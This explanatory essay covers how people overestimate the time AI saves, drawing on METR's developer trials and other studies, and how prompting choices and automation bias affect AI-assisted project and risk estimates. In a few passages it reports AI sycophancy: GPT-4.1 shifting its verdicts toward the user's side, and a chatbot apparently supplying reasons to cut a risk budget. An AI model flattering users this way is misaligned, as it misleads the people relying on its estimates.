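AI can make a schedule more optimistic even if nobody asks it for an estimate. Suppose a report would normally take a team ten days, and the manager promises it in five because the team now has a chatbot. If the chatbot saves only one day, the report will be four days late. Researchers use the term "speedup illusion" for the error of expecting work with AI to take less time than it does.

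### Forecasts for very short tasks

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for the illusion in a preregistered study of 1,237 American adults. Of these, 401 read descriptions of short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article, and predicted how long they would take. The other 836 did the tasks, either unaided or with GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer ran.

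People's predictions for unaided work were within three seconds of the actual times on average, but tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted. The average for unaided work was close because predictions that were 29 seconds too short for tasks like summarising offset predictions that were 24 seconds too long for writing tasks.

Some of the predictors imagined getting help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected this to save only 17 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for AI. Nobody did the tasks with human help, so we can't tell whether 17 seconds was an accurate forecast.

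AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time on the easy ones. It did worst on a logic problem. People expected AI to save more than two minutes on that problem, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who didn't, because GPT-4o tended to give long, hard-to-follow answers.

### Where the extra time goes

The same team describes three more experiments, with 2,691 people in total, in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). One of them repeated the comparison with 600 predictors and 1,001 people who did the tasks:

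| | Predicted (seconds) | Actual (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. On the easy tasks, AI made people slower: they took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 without it. This was partly because everyone in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one message, even for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. But the predictors were also imagining work with AI, so this requirement doesn't explain why their forecasts were so far off.

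People in the AI group spent about 49 seconds writing messages and 38 seconds dealing with the answers. The predicted total was 43 seconds, only slightly longer than the time spent on the answers alone. Perhaps the predictors thought about getting an answer and forgot the time it takes to ask for one, though the experiment didn't test this.

The two papers seem to use different data, since their sample sizes and some of their tasks differ. For example, the harder medallist task asked for ten names in one paper and five in the other. But the same seven researchers ran both studies with nearly the same method, so the second result is a successful repeat by the same team rather than independent confirmation. They also recruited from the same website, so some people may have taken part in both studies.

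### Using AI doesn't seem to correct the illusion

In the speedup-illusion study, people who used AI more often were no better at predicting its effect on their time than those who used it less.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of experience directly with 592 people. Some first had to do two tasks with AI, and others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, although working alone was in fact slightly faster on average. The experiment measured only effects within a few minutes, and months of use could have a different effect.

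One possible reason is that work with AI feels easier, and people mistake less effort for less time. In the speedup-illusion study, people rated tasks with AI 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale, though most of the tasks were no quicker. The later experiment fits this explanation less well, because starting with AI changed people's beliefs about time but had no clear effect on their beliefs about effort.

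### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known measurement of the illusion in real work is from early 2025, and the AI tools it tested are now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before starting, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

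The results are easiest to compare for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. At those rates, a developer would plan 76 minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, then spend 119 minutes on it, an overrun of 57%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

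This differs from the planning fallacy because the developers were wrong even about their past work with AI. Recalling that work wouldn't have corrected their forecasts, so they would have needed timed records.

The developers were still fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They mainly misjudged how much AI would help.

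Becker and colleagues think that this optimism was partly to blame for the slowdown. Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed that it wasn't helping, but they sometimes kept trying. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work. One "wasted at least an hour" on an AI solution before writing the code by hand. The projects were also large and the developers knew them very well, which left less room for AI to help.

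The trial had only sixteen developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. If the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find that tasks take from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. But the developers would have been too optimistic even if AI had made no difference, so the evidence that they overestimated the time saved is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

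### Why the next trial was unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero.

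METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

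Suppose, for example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six fall from 60 hours to 52, and the measured saving is only 13%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

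METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on the trial and on conversations with participants, and thinks the trial probably underestimated the speedup. The trial's results don't show whether developers had become better at predicting how much time AI would save them. The trial also lacked the developers who expected the most from AI, whose forecasts would be the most useful to check.

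One solution is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that newer models save more time than older ones, but the pilot didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with using no AI.

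### What people report and what researchers measure

Few later studies compare the time people expected AI to save them with the time it actually saved them. Most either ask people how much time AI saves them or measure the time saved.

People often report very large time savings from AI. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be honest. With AI, a researcher might take an hour to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but they would never have spent a week on it. AI has then saved a week on the dashboard but has not brought the main project a week closer to finishing.

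METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, although their work may differ from other respondents'. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample wasn't representative.

Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can also change quickly. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that time, so the fall probably has more to do with how developers judged their savings, or with who answered the survey, than with the time AI actually saved.

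Measured savings tend to be smaller. The design-software company Figma tested its own AI tool on 50 designers and 50 product managers. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) report that those who finished the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool, and that the managers gained more than the designers.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports both measured and self-reported time savings for doctors using an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a survey, most of the doctors said they saved hours each week. The comparison isn't exact, because the logs covered only frequent users and the survey asked about time spent on records outside clinic hours.

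People can also underestimate how much time AI saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster. They guessed that it had made them about 35% more productive. The illusion that AI saves more time than it does may therefore be weaker when a task is well defined and AI is good at it.

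### Checking less to save time

A worker can also appear to save time by checking the AI's work less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of this. A sensible worker keeps looking for mistakes until the next minute of checking would cost more than it is worth. A worker who trusts the AI too much stops sooner and finishes earlier, but misses more mistakes. The net loss, in minutes, is:

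$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a mistake when there is one, and $m$ is the factor by which the worker overtrusts the AI. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 minutes and the worker thinks the AI makes a third as many mistakes as it does, so $m$ is 3. The worker spends 11 minutes less on checking but loses the equivalent of 20 minutes to the extra missed mistakes, for a net loss of 9 minutes. Timing the task would show only the 11 minutes saved. In a project, the loss may appear weeks later as unscheduled rework.

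### How a real saving can still make a project late

AI can make a project faster and still make it overrun by more, because an overrun depends on what the planner expected. Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI and the planner, being a little optimistic, thinks it would take 80. The planner expects AI to save 25%, but it saves 10%:

| | Planned (days) | Actual (days) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
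| Without AI | 80 | 100 | 25% |
| With AI | 60 | 90 | 50% |

With AI, the project finishes ten days sooner but overruns its estimate by 30 days instead of 20. The planner has misjudged both the work and the tool, and each error makes the other worse. If the client has booked a launch for day 60, the 30-day delay causes more trouble than the 20-day delay would have without AI.

Better AI won't necessarily solve this, because planners' expectations may rise faster than the real savings. If the real saving rises to 30% but the planner's expectation rises to 50%, the plan falls to 40 days and the project takes 70, a 75% overrun.

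### From single tasks to long projects

The direct evidence covers tasks of a few minutes to a few hours, so it doesn't show how large the illusion is for projects that last months. The illusion could be smaller, because a long project has more work for AI to speed up and the time spent writing a request matters less. It could also be larger, because AI usually speeds up only part of a project.

Suppose programming takes 30 days of a 100-day software project, and the rest goes on design, review, testing and waiting for decisions. If AI halves the programming time, the project takes 85 days. A planner who has seen the programming go twice as fast might expect 50. In general, if AI cuts the time for a share $f$ of the work by a fraction $s$, it shortens the whole project by $f \times s$, which here is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

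The saving can be even smaller if faster work in one step creates more work in another. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. In the example, ten extra days of review would reduce the saving to five days.

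Something similar can happen outside software. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, an AI scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 0.8 minutes per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter. The doctors made more eye contact with their patients instead. This may well be a better use of the time, but a clinic that had booked extra patients in the time saved would have run late.

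Asking an agent how long it will take doesn't correct the illusion. Current agents tend to overestimate their own running time, but their forecasts leave out the time people spend on the work. An organisation's records of past projects would include that time, but records from before it used AI can't show how much time AI saves, and those from a year ago may cover work done with tools that nobody uses any more.

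## Ways of asking that correct an optimistic plan

A planner can't retrain a model, but can choose what to show it, what to ask and in what order. Warning GPT-5.4 about its optimism changed its estimates without clearly improving them, so it is worth looking for something better than a warning. Six procedures are plausible candidates, and the evidence for them comes from quite different places:

| Procedure | People using AI | Models alone | People without AI |
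|---|---|---|---|
| Record the person's estimate first | Medical diagnosis, product ratings | – | – |
| Hide that estimate from the model | – | Disputes, yes-or-no decisions | – |
| Ask for several estimates | – | Probability and fact questions | Repeated guesses |
| List the tasks | – | Public events | Risk planning |
| Imagine that the project failed | AI critics in group decisions | Public events, written plans | Risk workshops |
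| Look up comparable projects | – | Public events | Transport projects |

None of these tests measured how far a person's final estimate, made with AI, was from the result of a real project.

### Recording the person's estimate first

A planner who sees the model's figure first may anchor on it without noticing. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents visited a house and valued it. Each had a booklet with recent sale prices nearby, and the researchers varied only the listing price, by up to 11% in either direction. The listing price shifted the valuations, but the agents insisted that it had no effect, even after hearing the results.

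The order in which people see information also matters when some of it comes from AI. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw an AI summary and user reviews, then reported their attitude and intention to buy. The summary influenced them more when it came first, but the reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second.

Writing down a figure first should therefore protect a realistic planner from an optimistic model, but it may also make an optimistic planner harder to correct. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that people who decide first rely less on wrong AI advice, but that experts who decide first also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgement. The overall gain in accuracy seems small. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on the AI's mistakes when they recorded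 a provisional judgement. It also cites two earlier experiments on the same idea, of which one found a marginal gain in accuracy and the other found no difference.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors, who used a customised version of GPT-4 on difficult cases. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. With only conventional sources, they averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

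The trial also exposed a flaw in the second arrangement. Doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 29 sampled cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers. The researchers chose this comparison only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very large. A planner can avoid this problem by recording an estimate first and keeping it out of the chat.

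### Hiding the estimate from the model

A simpler approach would be to mention the estimate and tell the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested instructions of this kind on GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after cooking, and asked each model which side it would take. Between versions of a dispute, they changed only the order of the two accounts and the labels showing which side was the user's.

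Switching the labels shifted GPT-4.1's answers, on average, by enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against one party into odds of more than 100 to 1 in its favour. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic biased it against the user.

Using a fresh copy of the model, with the parties identified only by neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", worked better. When the researchers passed the copy's answer back to the original conversation, GPT-4.1 adopted it 79% of the time, but more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). So a planner is better off reading the fresh copy's answer directly than asking the first chat to interpret it.

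Starting again in the same conversation isn't enough. In a related test on race and gender, the researchers added a version of each case without those details and told the models to judge only that version. The models' answers were further from those of a fresh copy than they were without this instruction.

For a project, this means opening a new chat, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and describing the work without the hoped-for date or budget. This brings $s$ to zero in the advice formula, which increases the model's influence whether the model is cautious or optimistic. The planner's optimism can still get in through the description, for example if the planner calls the job "a quick refit". The description should still include what the planner knows about the team and the client, but not the estimate based on that knowledge.

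### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than taking one, particularly if some time passes between them. Jhang tested a similar method with a model, asking for five estimates in one reply and averaging them. The test was part of the anchoring study described earlier, which also covered hindsight, base rates, combined events and default options.

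In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker and birdwatcher and estimated a 2% chance that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. When it was asked instead for five estimates with weights, its recorded answer was 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates come from a single reply and depend on one another, so averaging them removes little error, as with two forecasters whose errors are strongly correlated.

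Before collecting the main data, Jhang fixed 45 statistical tests and a minimum size for an effect to matter. Some tests measured the biases themselves, and others compared asking for five estimates with asking for one. Eleven found an effect in a clear direction, but only one effect was clearly above the minimum, and it was harmful. It occurred when Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one moved the model's answers about ten points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about four points closer.

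The effect on anchoring was just as uneven. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for irrelevant numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

In a follow-up, Jhang tested four other model versions, mostly small or medium-sized, on two kinds of problem with exact answers: updating a probability after new evidence, and working out a success rate from facts described as either successes or failures.

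| What the prompt asked for | Average error, updating (points) | Average error, successes or failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| A short calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Five estimates gave worse results on the updating problems and better results on the others, though one model, Gemma-4-26B, accounted for most of the gain from weighted estimates. Asking for weights raised the updating error by 2.75 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates made almost no difference (0.05 points), so asking for weights seems to increase the error by changing the estimates the model produces.

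The short calculation did best, but these prompts contained every number it needed, and forecasting questions seldom do. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request on four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. Telling the models to update probabilities formally raised their Brier scores by 0.030, from a typical level of about 0.21. Only one other addition had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and it also made the forecasts worse.

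Letting a model give probabilities freely and rescaling them afterwards is a smaller change that may be more useful. For problems with three possible outcomes, Jhang found that this made models slightly more accurate, with an average error of 7.4 points compared with 8.7 when the prompt said the probabilities had to total 100%. Suppose a model gives a project a 60% chance of finishing on time, a 40% chance of finishing late and a 20% chance of being abandoned. These total 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. Rescaling removes the kind of contradiction that paired questions reveal, but if the model's estimates are too optimistic about finishing on time, the rescaled figures will be too.

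### Listing the tasks

Breaking a project into tasks should help because people forget parts of the work. Models are good at listing tasks, but the evidence that doing so improves their forecasts is weak. In the tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, breaking an event into parts made the Brier score 0.007 worse, and breaking up the time period made it 0.008 better. Neither change was statistically significant, and the questions weren't about projects.

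Adding up the most likely time for each task can also make a plan optimistic. Suppose a job has ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of taking two days and a 20% chance of taking seven. The most likely times add up to 20 days. But each task takes three days on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7), so the average total is 30 days. If the tasks are independent, the chance of finishing in 20 days is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. It is better to ask the model for each task's average time, including the bad cases, than for its most likely time.

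This still leaves out any risk that nobody listed. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) reviews a tram project whose planners had identified 237 risks in a 2005 draft of the business case. For the final version in 2007, the planners ran a simulation that repeatedly combined the likelihood and cost of each risk. They concluded with 90% certainty that an extra 15% on the construction cost would be enough, but the tram overran by 52%.

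Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the simulation probably increased the planners' optimism because it made subjective guesses look objective. They had the benefit of hindsight, and Flyvbjerg has long promoted the alternative method, but rail data available at the time already suggested that 15% was far too low. A language model could list 237 risks in a few minutes, with a likelihood and cost for each, and the total would have the same weakness.

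### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, planners assume that the project has already failed and explain why, so they can't answer "not much", as they could if asked "what could go wrong?" According to *Adaptive Planning*, coming up with these reasons reduces people's overconfidence more than other ways of criticising a plan do. The paper compares students' and GPT-4's explanations for the failure of the same plan.

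The best evidence comes from people working without AI. *The premortem* describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six learned either brainstorming or the premortem. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding rare, disastrous risks that the planners of the original project had missed.

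For models, the benefit depends on the task. A premortem instruction improved the forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' tests by only 0.008, which could be due to chance. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4's plans had about 1.5 fewer failures per task on average when it first ran through a set of checks for possible failures. Better plans should run late less often, but the study didn't collect time or cost estimates.

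An AI can also play the critic in a group. People assigned to argue against a plan often do it half-heartedly, because they don't believe what they are saying and colleagues may dislike them for it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI critic led teams to examine information more carefully when predicting risks, and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. Of these tests with people and AI, this one comes closest to studying a project's risks. Working with an AI critic also takes mental effort. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior team member felt less alone in disagreeing, but another doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

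A premortem can fail because the planner reads a dozen convincing reasons for delay and still keeps the original date. Putting a number on each reason can help prevent this. For example, a 30% chance of a ten-day permit delay adds three days to the expected duration. Because models respond to the wording of a question, it is safer not to ask for a fixed number of risks, or to ask for the overall chance of failure in the same conversation.

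### Looking up comparable projects

Reference class forecasting doesn't depend on a complete list of tasks or risks. It is the best-supported of the six methods for large projects, but the evidence comes from planning done without AI.

Tests on models cover only a weak version of reference-class forecasting, in which the model has to supply the past frequency itself. Schoenegger and colleagues found that telling models to start from how often similar events had happened improved the Brier score by 0.011. Asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur improved it by 0.014. These gains were significant in a simpler analysis but not in the main one, and they disappeared when the researchers combined the two instructions. Asking for several reference classes improved the score by only 0.004. No one has tested whether a model with a search tool can assemble a sound reference class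 for a project, or whether a planner would then use it.

The arithmetic is easy once the data exist. Suppose a planner estimates that a short tram extension will cost £10 million, before any allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier give the uplifts, or percentage increases, that British transport guidance derived from 46 past rail projects. The budget is the estimate multiplied by one plus the uplift:

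| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Budget (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 14.0 |
| 80% | 57% | 15.7 |
| 90% | 68% | 16.8 |
| 95% | 80% | 18.0 |

The planner has to choose how much risk to accept. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planner needs £15.7 million. The planner can also report a range from £14.0 million, which the cost has a 50% chance of exceeding, to £18.0 million, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. This range leaves out about half of such projects, which would cost less than £14.0 million. The same percentages appear in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), where a £4 billion rail project needs another £1.6 billion to reduce the risk of overrun to 50%, or another £2.7 billion to reduce it to 10%.

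The 46 overruns are measured against the estimate at the final decision to build, so an early, rough estimate may need a larger uplift.

Edinburgh's 52% overrun falls between the uplifts for 50% and 80% certainty. By this standard, the overrun was fairly ordinary for a rail project, and the budget was extremely optimistic.

### How a bad reference class spoils the estimate

Suppose the planner asks a chatbot for comparable projects and it answers, without looking anything up, that tram extensions usually overrun by 10% and at worst by 20%. The "worst case" is then £12 million, but more than half of the rail projects overran by more than 20%. The answer looks like a real outside view, so the planner becomes more confident in a budget that is still much too low. This risk is plausible. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by models and by experts, and lists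 unsubstantiated estimates among the three main shortcomings of the models' documents.

Data from real projects can mislead too. A 2005 draft of the business case for Edinburgh's tram classed it as standard civil engineering. The planners' source had data on only three projects in that category, all of them roads. A later comparison used seven light-rail schemes, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. For the £10 million extension, that suggests a ceiling of £12.5 million. But seven projects are too few to rule out rare, large overruns. If one scheme in ten overran by more than 25%, a random sample of seven would include no such scheme 48% of the time ($0.9^7$).

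In a larger set of 63 light-rail projects from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's database, about 6% overran by at least 143%. A budget with 95% certainty would therefore have to be more than £24 million, compared with £18 million in the table. Flyvbjerg and Budzier don't recommend using light rail alone, because its overruns are statistically similar to those of other rail projects and narrowing the class discards information. Still, the estimate for a bad outcome depends heavily on which records the planner uses.

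A planner can guard against most of this by asking the model for each comparable project's name, original estimate, final cost and source, and then opening the sources. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest using at least 20 to 30 projects, and the planner should decide which kinds of project count as comparable before seeing their overruns. Some plans have no comparable projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that the method doesn't apply to radically new designs.

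Even a good reference class won't correct a plan if the planner then argues the result down. The 2005 draft cut its uplift from 44% to 24% because the planners believed they were managing the risks well, which nobody could check until construction began. An agreeable chatbot would readily supply reasons for a similar cut. Taking the same 20 percentage points off the tram extension's 57% uplift would leave an uplift of 37% and a budget of £13.7 million. More than half of the past rail projects overran by more than 37%.

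## Relying on AI estimates in high-stakes approvals

Hospital committees approving treatments, councils approving tram lines, and AI company managers approving new model releases often rely partly on risk estimates that someone else made. If an AI model produced those estimates, the approver needs to know how large an error would change the decision.

### How a few points reverse a decision

Suppose a factory wants to install a new control system. The system brings a benefit worth $2 million, and if it later fails, the accident costs $20 million. The owner should approve it if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit:

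$$p \times L < B$$

Here $p$ is the chance of failure, $L$ is the loss and $B$ is the benefit. The highest acceptable risk is $B/L$, or 10%.

| True risk | AI's estimate | Decision | Average result of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | Approve | Gain of $0.4 million |
| 8% | 12% | Reject | Gain of $0.4 million missed |
| 12% | 12% | Reject | Loss of $0.4 million avoided |
| 12% | 8% | Approve | Loss of $0.4 million |
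| 3% | 7% | Approve | Gain of $1.4 million |

If the approval limit is between 8% and 12%, estimating a 12% risk as 8%, or an 8% risk as 12%, reverses the decision. Estimating a 3% risk as 7% is also a four-point error, but it doesn't change the decision.

A consistent bias in risk estimates adds up over many decisions. Suppose the owner considers 100 such systems, with true risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%. With accurate estimates, the owner approves the safer half and gains an expected total of about $50 million. If the AI understates every risk by four points, the owner also approves about 20 systems with true risks between 10% and 14%, which lose about $8 million in total. If it overstates every risk by four points, the owner rejects about 20 worthwhile systems and misses about $8 million in gains. Understated risk is easier to notice afterwards because accidents usually attract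 more attention than missed benefits.

A low AI estimate can bring an approver's own risk estimate below the approval threshold even if the approver only partly accepts the AI's figure. For example, an approver who correctly puts the risk at 12%, sees an AI estimate of 6% and moves 40% of the way towards it ends up at 9.6%, just below the threshold.

The highest acceptable risk falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss from a failure would be a thousand times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk is 0.1%. Estimates of 0.05% and 0.2% then lead to opposite decisions, and telling such small risks apart takes a lot of evidence.

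Release decisions for AI models often use capability levels instead of a single probability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards meant to reduce those risks sufficiently. Deciding what is sufficient still requires judging how likely the safeguards are to fail and how bad a failure would be.

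### Professionals given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. An approver might pass a project because the AI's risk figure is low, despite warnings in the file, or never ask about flooding because the AI's list of risks left it out.

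Following advice is not a bias in itself, so researchers test for automation bias by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to an approval based on an AI's risk estimate. Twenty radiology residents each read 15 invented breast-imaging reports and chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan and ordinary screening. Each report gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate typically about 41 percentage points away, and no resident saw both.

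Early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimates were sensible and 45.3% when they were misleading. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the AI understated the risk of a malignant case, and from 76% to 48% when it overstated the risk of a benign one. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether sensible estimates improved anyone's decisions.

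Training in AI use doesn't seem to prevent people from following flawed AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison,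 so the course may still have reduced the bias somewhat.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Unlike the two trials above, this study had a control group that worked without AI. The other caseworkers saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set each chatbot's accuracy, from 53% to 100%.

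| Professionals | No AI | Good advice | Bad advice | How often the bad advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage radiology residents | – | 77% | 45% | Every case |
| Advanced radiology residents | – | 91% | 89% | Every case |
| AI-trained physicians | – | 85% | 73% | Half the cases |
| Caseworkers | 49% | 76% | 57% | 27% to 47% of questions |

The caseworkers did better with even the worst chatbots than with none, because those chatbots were still right more often than caseworkers working alone. But individual wrong suggestions did a lot of harm, cutting accuracy by two thirds on the questions that the control group found easiest.

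The same trial also found that caseworkers relied too little on the chatbot when it was right. Their accuracy stopped rising as fast as the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. On the hardest questions, the control group scored 22% and caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". People often can't tell whether an AI is right, so they can accept its wrong suggestions and reject its correct ones.

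A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found a similar loss. Physicians using a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The meta-analyses of human-AI teams found the same pattern when the AI performs better than the human.

### Whether expertise or explanations help

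An earlier experiment found that expertise protects people only partly, whereas the residents' results suggest that it protects them almost completely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

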